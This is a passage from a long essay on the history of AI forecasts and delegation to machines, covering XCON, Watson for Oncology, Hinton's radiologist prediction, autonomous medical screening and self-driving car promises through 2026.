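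*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* reported a test of later commercial programs, including QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-I, on 105 difficult cases written up by ten expert clinicians. The testers still had to enter every case in each developer's own vocabulary, and no program was best on every measure.

### XCON, which people used every day

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that didn't work together. Employees called technical editors checked the orders and drew up assembly instructions. Polit, writing from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, says they had become a bottleneck. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for the job.

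John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote an expert system for it, first called R1 and later XCON. It starts with the order and applies whichever rule fits, adding missing parts and placing components until no rule applies. The rules are very specific. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* reprints one with fourteen conditions for deciding whether a certain kind of disk drive should go into the top space of a cabinet.

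In 1979 McDermott promised DEC a program that would get at least 75% of orders right. That autumn six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders, spending about an hour on each after the first two. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* (1981) that they found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the 50 orders (76%) were right. Ten of the mistakes were in finer details than the human editors worked out. The experts were impressed, and DEC began using the program in January 1980.

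People at DEC expected the program to get 90% of orders right soon. But from May to December 1980, the staff who supervised it filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two fifths of these reports were due to data entry errors or misunderstandings by the person filing the report. The rest, roughly a quarter of all orders, involved real faults in the rules or the parts database. McDermott attributed the faults to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Although the 50 test orders were real and recent, they were a poor predictor of how the program would perform on the next few thousand.

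Some problems were unrelated to accuracy. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that the program completed incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. His plant preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott's group spent less than a person-month changing the program to allow this.

XCON did improve. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, which would mean it got between 1,600 and 4,000 wrong. DEC estimated that XCON saved the company $25 million a year, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave the same figure, while the Auckland text gives about $40 million. Neither estimate comes with a comparable figure for the program's maintenance costs.

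Maintaining XCON took a lot of work. It had about 750 rules in 1979, 2,500 by the time Polit wrote, 6,200 by 1987 and 10,129 by September 1988. About half the rules changed every year because DEC kept bringing out new products. At 6,200 rules, that meant about 3,100 changes a year, or about twelve every working day. Wright (1993) calls keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback of the approach. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, but gave no figure. DEC trained maintainers through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. It eventually designed a new programming language, largely to make XCON easier to change.

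### Why DEC could delegate and a hospital could not

XCON started from a written purchase order that was complete enough for the job. DEC made or chose the parts and set the rules for connecting them, so an expert could in principle say which configurations were correct. McDermott also found that the task could be divided into steps that, done in the right order, never had to be undone. Diagnosis has none of these advantages. The evidence arrives a little at a time, much of it depends on what someone noticed, and early conclusions often have to be withdrawn.

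XCON's output was also easy to check. Technicians assembled the machine from XCON's diagrams, and if a cable was too short, they found out at the plant. Because errors usually surfaced before they did much damage, an error rate of 2 to 5% was tolerable. The same rate would be more dangerous in diagnosing bacterial meningitis, which can kill within days if untreated.

XCON worked autonomously only in a limited sense. In 1980 a supervisor examined every diagram, and the assembly line served as a test even without a supervisor. DEC also owned the whole process, which no hospital did with MYCIN. DEC paid for the program, kept the savings, and employed staff to turn each error report into a better rule.

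McDermott worried that DEC's managers had not understood what they were getting. A finished program is supposed to have no bugs, he wrote. "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." XCON would keep making mistakes as long as it kept learning new products, and he wondered whether any large corporation would be emotionally ready to give responsibility to a program it knew was fallible.

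### The forecasts of the 1980s

In 1970 the physician William Schwartz predicted in the New England Journal of Medicine that by 2000 computers would have an entirely new role in medicine, as a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect. In 1987 he and two computer scientists, Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits, wrote in the same journal that major problems remained before anyone could build a truly reliable consultation program. They were right to be cautious, since doctors in 2000 still diagnosed most patients without such help.

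Several hundred expert systems were in industrial use by the mid-1980s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985). In 1987 IBM's head of AI told *Time* that the company had 50 running and that the number should double each year for the next few years. Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. Both forecasts were about adoption, and a company could have 2,000 small advisory programs on employees' desks while the employees still made every decision.

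Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii collected success stories in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988). A journal printed several reviews of the book together. One reviewer welcomed its dozens of examples of systems that covered their costs. Another called the book "disappointing stuff" and asked why so many systems remained "fascinating demonstrators rather than real world tools". Both could be right, because a book of successes can't show how many attempts failed.

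Governments backed larger projects. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a ten-year plan for computers that would use logic to reason over large stores of knowledge. One original target was a system that would translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. Feigenbaum and McCorduck took the plan seriously and warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

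After ten years, Japanese engineers had built working machines with hundreds of processors for running logic programs. They had no translator or conversational machine of the kind the plan described, and hardly anyone wanted to buy the hardware because ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper. The ministry gave the software away. American dominance of the computer industry grew, so the warning was wrong too. A University of New Hampshire timeline of AI lists the project's failure and the difficulty of maintaining expert systems as causes of the slump in AI that began around 1989.

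The United States responded with the Strategic Computing programme, on which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA promised three demonstrations: a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle followed test roads, and in 1987 it crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at walking pace. DARPA dropped it before the end of the decade. None of the three led to machines that the armed forces used without supervision. The agency had more success with a scheduling program for military transport, which was used during the Gulf War of 1990–91. DARPA later said the program had repaid all the agency's spending on AI, but it too was a tool for human planners.

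### Brittleness

In *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) wrote that expert systems had been mildly successful in industry and had just entered a bust. He blamed their simple picture of the world, which made them "extremely brittle" when a case fell outside the narrow range their rules covered. He added that attempts to broaden that picture had been frustratingly difficult.

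A program is brittle if its performance collapses without warning when a case falls outside its knowledge. A human specialist usually notices when a case is odd. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat gave the example of a medical program that, given a description of a rusty old car, might diagnose measles, because its rules cover spots but don't check that the patient is a person.

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) helps to explain why this was hard to fix. The practical systems of the time combined knowledge that experts had put into words with ready-made tactics. Systems that reasoned from first principles might have coped better with surprises, but they took such small steps that they were too slow for real problems, and people used them only for research. Developers therefore had to patch the practical systems by hand. For example, XCON's rules assumed that a customer would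 use the computer in a typical way. When DEC wanted it to handle customers with special requirements, McDermott's group had to add about a hundred rules.

When a program reports the same confidence for the rusty car as for a real patient, someone has to check every case, or at least decide beforehand which cases are safe to give it. DEC could come close to deciding beforehand because it knew what was in its own catalogue.

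Sceptics can also underrate a technology, as Brooks's column shows. He was nearly as doubtful about neural networks, programs that learn from examples, which were then coming back into fashion. He mocked Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor, saying he had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete within a year because people would talk to such networks in English. Looking back in 2025, Brooks found that Widrow had written only that people would teach the new machines "in the environment and with the language of men", and admitted overstating the claim. Brooks now thought Widrow was right about the direction, but that getting there took decades of work and more than a billion times as many adjustable weights as the machine Widrow was planning.

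### Formulas that beat the experts

Expert systems copied the way specialists reason. Older research suggested that this goal was too modest, because a simple formula makes many predictions at least as well as a specialist does.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to predict outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. He called them clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence mentally, and statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule such as a weighted sum combines it. Meehl found about twenty studies that allowed a comparison, and in all but one the rule was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

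Lewis Goldberg later tested a simple formula on a personality questionnaire that psychologists used to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. The formula adds three of the questionnaire's scores, subtracts two others, and compares the result with a cutoff. It was right for 70% of 861 patients, while the 29 judges who read the same questionnaires were each right for between 55% and 67%. The judges still did worse than the formula after extra practice with immediate feedback. In a 1989 review of this work in Science, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl added that even when judges were told the formula's answer for each patient, every one of them would have done better by always following it.

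William Grove and colleagues published the fullest review in 2000, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) covering 136 comparisons of mechanical and expert prediction in health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

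The most likely explanation is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person's weighting of those facts changes with mood, fatigue and the last memorable case. Yu and colleagues similarly explained MYCIN's score by saying that the program always considered rare diseases and never based a conclusion on one isolated finding.

Experts mostly kept making the decisions themselves. Some argued that statistics describe groups and don't apply to the individual in front of them. Meehl answered that anyone who has to act on one uncertain case should still prefer the method that is right more often. Others felt it was cold to decide a person's future by arithmetic, though one can reply that using a less accurate method is hardly kinder. Status and income surely mattered too. Experts would have had to adopt formulas that replaced their own judgement, and no one above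 them was measuring how accurate that judgement was.

But part of the resistance was reasonable, and Meehl himself supplied the best argument for it. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, an observer who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. No formula lists every such fact. However, people see such exceptions too often, as Goldberg's judges did when they departed from a rule that was more accurate than they were. It is sensible to let experts overrule the formula and to record how often they were right to do so.

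Formulas also tend to be less accurate outside the place where they were developed. At Leeds in 1972, the surgeon Tim de Dombal's team tested a statistical program on 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain. It diagnosed 91.8% correctly, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor on each case. Other hospitals that tried it never reached the same accuracy, probably because their patients had a different mix of diseases and their doctors recorded symptoms differently. Doctors elsewhere who declined to rely on the Leeds result therefore made a sound judgement, whatever their motives.

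Another reason is that, by Grove's figures, the formula had no substantial advantage in about half the studies or more, so a clinic that switched would have paid for the change and gained little accuracy. To be worthwhile, the switch would have had to save the expert's time, and it usually didn't, because someone still had to interview the patient and score the answers before using the formula.

American lenders had fewer of these difficulties. From around the 1960s, they increasingly used scoring formulas instead of loan officers' judgement to decide who got consumer credit. The facts the formulas needed were already on the application form, each loan was small, and the lender learned within months or years who had failed to repay. The lender also bore the losses and could tell its loan officers to follow the score.

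## Medical AI and the forecast that radiologists would go, 2011 to 2026

IBM next tried to bring AI into medicine, which lacked most of the advantages that had let American lenders rely on formulas. In February 2011 its Watson computer, which answered questions in ordinary English, beat the champion Ken Jennings on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, warned colleagues that the machine was made to predict answers to trivia questions and might fail a second-grade reading test. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr 2021), they listened politely and did little about it. Ferrucci left IBM in 2012.

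### Watson at MD Anderson

IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called health care the company's "moon shot", and IBM started with cancer. In June 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed a contract for Oncology Expert Advisor, a system that would read patients' records and the medical literature and suggest treatments. MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer", beginning with leukaemia. A month later MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) told patients that doctors would "soon" use the system and that the hospital hoped to have it eventually in all its clinics.

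The project cost $62 million over more than four years. The trade magazine CIO, citing the University of Texas's internal audit, reported that almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, and that the hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times. In September 2016 no doctor was using the system to treat patients, and no other hospital had tried it. IBM and the university had agreed that it was not ready for clinical use, and it never reached routine use under supervision.

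Part of the trouble was that Watson struggled to read doctors' notes, which are full of abbreviations, slips and private shorthand. The hospital also kept enlarging the task. It started with one blood disorder, added five more kinds of leukaemia after eight months, and then added lung cancer. In 2016 the hospital switched to a new records system, and nobody connected Watson to it.

The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and expressly gave no opinion on whether the system worked. Best Practice AI quotes IBM's defence that the system's recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time and that the hospital could probably have put it into use.

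### What agreement with doctors measured

IBM's other cancer product, Watson for Oncology, which it developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, did reach patients. By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes how it worked. A couple of dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors decided what it should recommend for patients with particular characteristics. For each new patient, Watson then marked treatments green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended). It searched the literature for supporting articles, but its recommendations came from the doctors' instructions.

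STAT's reporters watched three cancer specialists train Watson on bladder cancer. For patients whose tumours remained after six rounds of chemotherapy, the specialists had little evidence for any treatment option, but they still had to give each one a colour rating. The training gave Watson these doctors' preferences but no data on how long their patients had lived.

In this respect Watson was more like MYCIN than like the machine in IBM's advertisements, and it required some of the same manual work. At one Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. When a conference presentation changed the standard treatment for advanced lung cancer within a week, the trainers had to update Watson by hand.

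Most of the published research measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own specialists. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies from China, India and South Korea. Watson marked the specialists' choice green or orange in 81.5% of 1,807 cases, and green in 52.7% of 2,463 cases. The second sample is larger because one big Korean study did not report orange separately. Counting orange as agreement makes Watson look better, since every extra treatment it marks orange gives it another chance to match the doctors. In nearly 10% of cases in the seven studies with a full breakdown, the specialists chose a treatment that Watson had marked red, and in another 6% they chose one it did not offer.

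A disagreement between Watson and the doctors is hard to interpret, because either may have been wrong. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese comparison in which the main reason for disagreement was economic constraints. Agreement is little better as evidence, because Watson and the doctors could make the same mistake, and a system that always agreed would add nothing to their decisions. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and sensibly decided not to buy Watson, but that does not show which side chose the better treatments. The blinded ratings in the 1979 test of MYCIN were more informative because they also covered the doctors' prescriptions.

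In 2017 STAT found no independent study of whether Watson for Oncology helped patients. A year later it obtained documents describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). By June 2019 Watson was quickly losing popularity in South Korean hospitals, according to Song (2019). IBM shelved it at the end of 2020. In January 2022 the company agreed to sell its health data business, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*), after spending over $4 billion on medical data companies.

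### Hinton's forecast, ten years on

While Watson was still being trained, research on medical images had moved to deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from labelled examples. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on such networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that he allowed ten at most. Kawthalkar, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, dates the remark to 24 November 2016, which would put the ten-year deadline in November 2026.

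The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction about accuracy from the advice to stop training radiologists. That advice makes sense only if hospitals will soon need fewer of them.

Hinton was partly right about accuracy. By his five-year deadline, software had matched or beaten specialists on several narrow tasks in research tests. In December 2016 a Google team reported a network that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs about as well as eye specialists. In 2017 a Stanford group reported that its network beat the average of four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays. In 2020 another Google team reported in *Nature* that its software outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer on mammograms.

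For the full range of scans that a hospital radiologist sees, the evidence was against Hinton's forecast for longer. In September 2025 Datta and colleagues published *Radiology's Last Exam*, a test of 50 difficult cases of many kinds. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best general-purpose AI model 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same test. AI models are improving too fast for a 2025 result to settle the ten-year version of his forecast, which runs to November 2026.

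By July 2025 the FDA had listed about 1,250 authorised medical devices that use AI for narrow tasks, roughly three quarters of them in radiology. The best evidence that such software can save labour comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. Swedish programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, the software scored every exam for risk, and most of the low-scoring ones had only one reader. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among nearly 106,000 women, this cut readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

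Hinton's advice implied that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, and that prediction was wrong. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One prestigious hospital may have grown faster than most, but national figures also contradict the prediction. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts average pay at $571,000 in 2025. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists put the shortfall of consultants at 29% in 2024.

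The shortage had not ended when the ten years were up. In November 2026, *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) still described growing numbers of scans and too few radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reported that the San Francisco Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners, so a shortage of them is evidence of demand for scans, and only indirectly of demand for radiologists.

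An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If programmes had followed the advice and stopped admitting trainees in 2017, the classes of 2022 to 2026 would be missing, which is roughly 5,000 radiologists out of fewer than 40,000.

In May 2025, Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. The Decoder quotes him saying that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". The correction makes his forecast about accuracy look better, but it does less to justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals could do that only if analysing images were nearly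 all radiologists did.

### Why accurate software did not remove the job

A radiologist who opens a chest X-ray ordered for suspected pneumonia also looks for a collapsed lung, a broken rib, a misplaced tube and a small tumour. A program that detects pneumonia better than she does covers only one of these findings. Hospitals can buy more programs, but their false alarms add up. Suppose 20 programs each look for one finding, and each correctly clears 95% of the patients who don't have it. If their errors are independent, all 20 programs will clear only 0.95^20, or 36%, of patients with none of the findings. If each program correctly clears 99%, that figure rises to 82%. Rare findings are also harder for programs to learn because there are few examples.

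Accuracy also tends to fall when software moves to a new hospital, as it did with the Leeds program for abdominal pain. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions and then tested them at a third. The networks gave a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it 93% of the time at the original institutions and 82% of the time at the new one. They could also tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Because pneumonia was common in the images from one hospital and rare in those from the other, the networks could improve their accuracy by recognising the source, but this did not help at other hospitals.

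Poor images can make medical AI hard to use in clinics. When Google tried its eye-screening system in 11 Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. A test on good archived images would not have revealed this problem.

Reading images is also a smaller part of radiologists' work than outsiders assume. A study at three hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on other tasks, such as supervising scans, carrying out procedures, teaching, and talking to other doctors and patients. If software took over all the reading and the other work stayed the same for each scan, a department would need 64% of its former staff. It would need all of them again once the number of scans rose by 56%. If software only halved the reading time, it would need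 all of them again after a 22% rise.

Rises of that size have happened before. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists' output rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans, according to studies that Mousa cites. From 2000 to 2008, the number of scans per insured patient grew by 60%. Better scanners and an aging population contributed to this growth, but so did faster reading, which removed a bottleneck. Doctors order more scans when results come back the same day.

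Even where software could read a scan alone, the rules usually require a doctor to read it too. The makers of most radiology software sell it as an aid, so the radiologist who signs the report remains responsible and has to look at the images. American law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays separately for the doctor's interpretation of a scan, so a hospital that dropped the doctor would generally lose that fee. A legislature or an insurer could remove these obstacles without any advance in AI.

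Radiologists who supervise an AI may not make good use of its predictions. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), showing radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Goldberg's judges had treated his formula in much the same way. The Swedish trial saved labour because it used the software's score to decide how many people should read an exam, rather than only giving them another opinion.

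Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task to a machine without understanding the task well enough to notice the machine's errors. If that is right, hospitals have to keep teaching trainees to read scans even as the software improves, which is nearly the opposite of what Hinton advised.

### Diagnosis with no doctor looking

The clearest exception began with screening for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the retina without symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular checks, but many don't get them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to make a screening decision with no clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software then refers the patient to an eye specialist, calls for a repeat screening in 12 months, or rejects the photographs.

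Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind this decision in 2018. Its conditions were unusually close to real use. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where the staff taking the photographs had no experience of eye imaging. An independent reading centre judged the same patients' eyes from more detailed images. The researchers and the FDA had agreed the pass marks beforehand.

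| | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The software gave a result for 96% of patients. About 24% of those in the analysis had the disease. At that rate, among 1,000 people, the device would miss about 31 of the 240 with the disease and needlessly refer about 71 of the other 760. Such an error rate would be intolerable in an emergency department, but it is acceptable here because the disease usually advances slowly, a missed patient should be back in a year, and many people would otherwise not be examined at all. The device also checks for only one disease, so it avoids the problem of the long list.

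Even so, adoption was slow. The device didn't get its own billing code until 2021. Wu and colleagues (2023) found about 15,000 claims for AI eye screening in a large database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023. More than 30 million people in the country have diabetes.

Chest X-rays came next. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports X-rays on its own if it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated what a commercial tool of this kind could do, using X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Set to be extremely cautious, the tool caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays but could clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or about 8% of the whole workload. It would also have cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, one of them with a critical finding, so about 1 in 13 of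 the 130 reports it issued alone would have been wrong, though mostly about minor matters. The saving would be larger in a clinic where most patients are healthy. Vara's certification for breast screening also lets software clear the scans that are easily judged normal.

The newest case is a pilot that Utah began in January 2026, in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it keeps to a contract that sets safety and privacy rules. The agent may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

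The pilot removes supervision in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone, calling a clinician when its rules require it. By the rule of three, 250 requests without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.2%, and 1,250 would lower that bound to 0.24%.

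Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months Doctronic's agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors, who worked for the company, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. Its own analyses, summarised in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated none of the disagreements reported in roughly the first three months worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The state's medical licensing board nevertheless asked for the pilot to stop. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

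From January to September 2026, the pilot received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If the thresholds count completed renewals, no group of medicines can have reached the stage where the system works alone yet. Utah is still expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

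## Self-driving cars, 2004 to November 2026

Driverless cars provide much better evidence than medical software of what happens when a machine works unsupervised. Medical software has done little unsupervised work, while driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on American streets, and their operators must report crashes to the federal government. Driving takes less training than medicine, but the forecasts went wrong in a similar way. People saw an impressive demonstration and expected general use within a few years.

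### The desert races

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to run without a crew by 2015. To help reach it, DARPA, the agency that had paid for the driverless army vehicle of the 1980s, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started on 13 March 2004. The best one, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after 7.4 miles.

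Progress after that was quick. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and a Stanford University car won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA held a third race on the streets of a closed air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other vehicles. Six finished, and the winner was sponsored by General Motors (GM). Two months later GM's head of research, Larry Burns, said that the company would test driverless cars by 2015 and have them on the road around 2018. Neither GM nor the army came close to meeting its target date.

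Some experts instead underestimated what computers could do. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers would find very hard, because nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows. Google's test cars were driving in ordinary city traffic by 2010. Levy and Murnane were thinking of hand-written rules, but engineers used laser scanners, detailed maps and software that learns from examples.

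The races were very weak evidence of reliability. A single 132-mile run without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails less often than about once every 44 miles (by the rule of three). The United States has roughly one reported injury for every 1.3 million miles of driving. A car could have won the race and still been tens of thousands of times too unreliable to carry passengers without a human driver.

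### What the companies promised

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired many engineers from the races. Over the next decade its managers and the carmakers made a series of dated promises. (Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.)

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | In 2017 volunteers near Phoenix got rides with a safety driver. Driverless rides opened to the public there in October 2020 |
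| Ford, August 2016 | Mass-produced cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxis (driverless taxis) in big cities in 2019 | GM's company Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
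| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million rides a day | Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi passengers rode in 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

Google and GM did start services, each about three years late and in a small area. Waymo has done better than any of its rivals, but the million rides a day it promised would be about 14 times what it provides in late 2026.

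In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) lists 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled, even late. Eighteen failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 15%, but that bound is too low because the forecasts concerned one technology and many of the executives were repeating each other. Brooks also chose the list and applied a strict standard.

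Waymo's promises for the year ahead have been much more reliable. It said it would add two cities in 2025 and did, bringing the total to five. It promised five more for 2026 and exceeded that. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives the November total as 15 cities, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas. Waymo already had a working service when it made these promises and mostly had to repeat it in new places, whereas the executives of 2016 were predicting when a technology that had yet to be invented would be ready.

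### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

On 1 January 2018, when most of these promises were still unresolved, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called expert systems brittle in 1988, published his own dated forecasts. He promised to score them every year until 2050. Most of the forecasts gave only the earliest year in which an event might happen.

| Forecast | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
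|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, because the cars that seemed to do this had human help |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Right, called 18 months early |
| A major city reserves a district for driverless cars | 2027 (and by 2031) | Right about 2027, probably too optimistic about 2031 |
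| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere, even within a restricted area | 2032 | Still open |

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event comes early, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every invention would have a nearly perfect score for decades. Brooks deserves credit because his dates were specific and contradicted what the industry was telling investors. He was far closer than Ford, GM or Musk, though many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

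In July 2026, Brooks relaxed the terms of his 50-city forecast in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Services with remote human help would now count, but those with a safety driver in a front seat would not. He still declared the forecast right, since Waymo was heading for ten cities and could hardly reach 50 in 2027. Waymo then grew faster than he had assumed. It is now in 15 cities, so it would need to slightly more than triple in a year, rather than grow fivefold as he had pictured. That is still unlikely, but the total also depends on how cities are counted. Phoenix, Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale are all among the 100 biggest, and Waymo's Phoenix service covers parts of all four.

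Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for cases where something looks like what people promised but isn't, and Waymo is his main example. He argues that when companies said cars would drive themselves, everyone understood that no human would take part. In industry terms, this meant level 4 automation, in which a car needs no human to take over as long as it stays within a set area and suitable weather. Waymo's cars rely on three groups of people: agents whom passengers can call, staff who give the cars instructions remotely, and gig workers who come out to shut a door left open. On this view, the executives' promise remains unfulfilled, and Brooks was right to doubt it.

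Critics say that Rodney Brooks grades his own predictions and changes the criteria. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, one commenter accused him of "rules lawyering" and cited California figures for 2024 that put Waymo at about 10,000 miles between disengagements. Another replied that the figure leaves out remote advice, because a disengagement means a return to manual control, and that it was the companies that had changed the definition.

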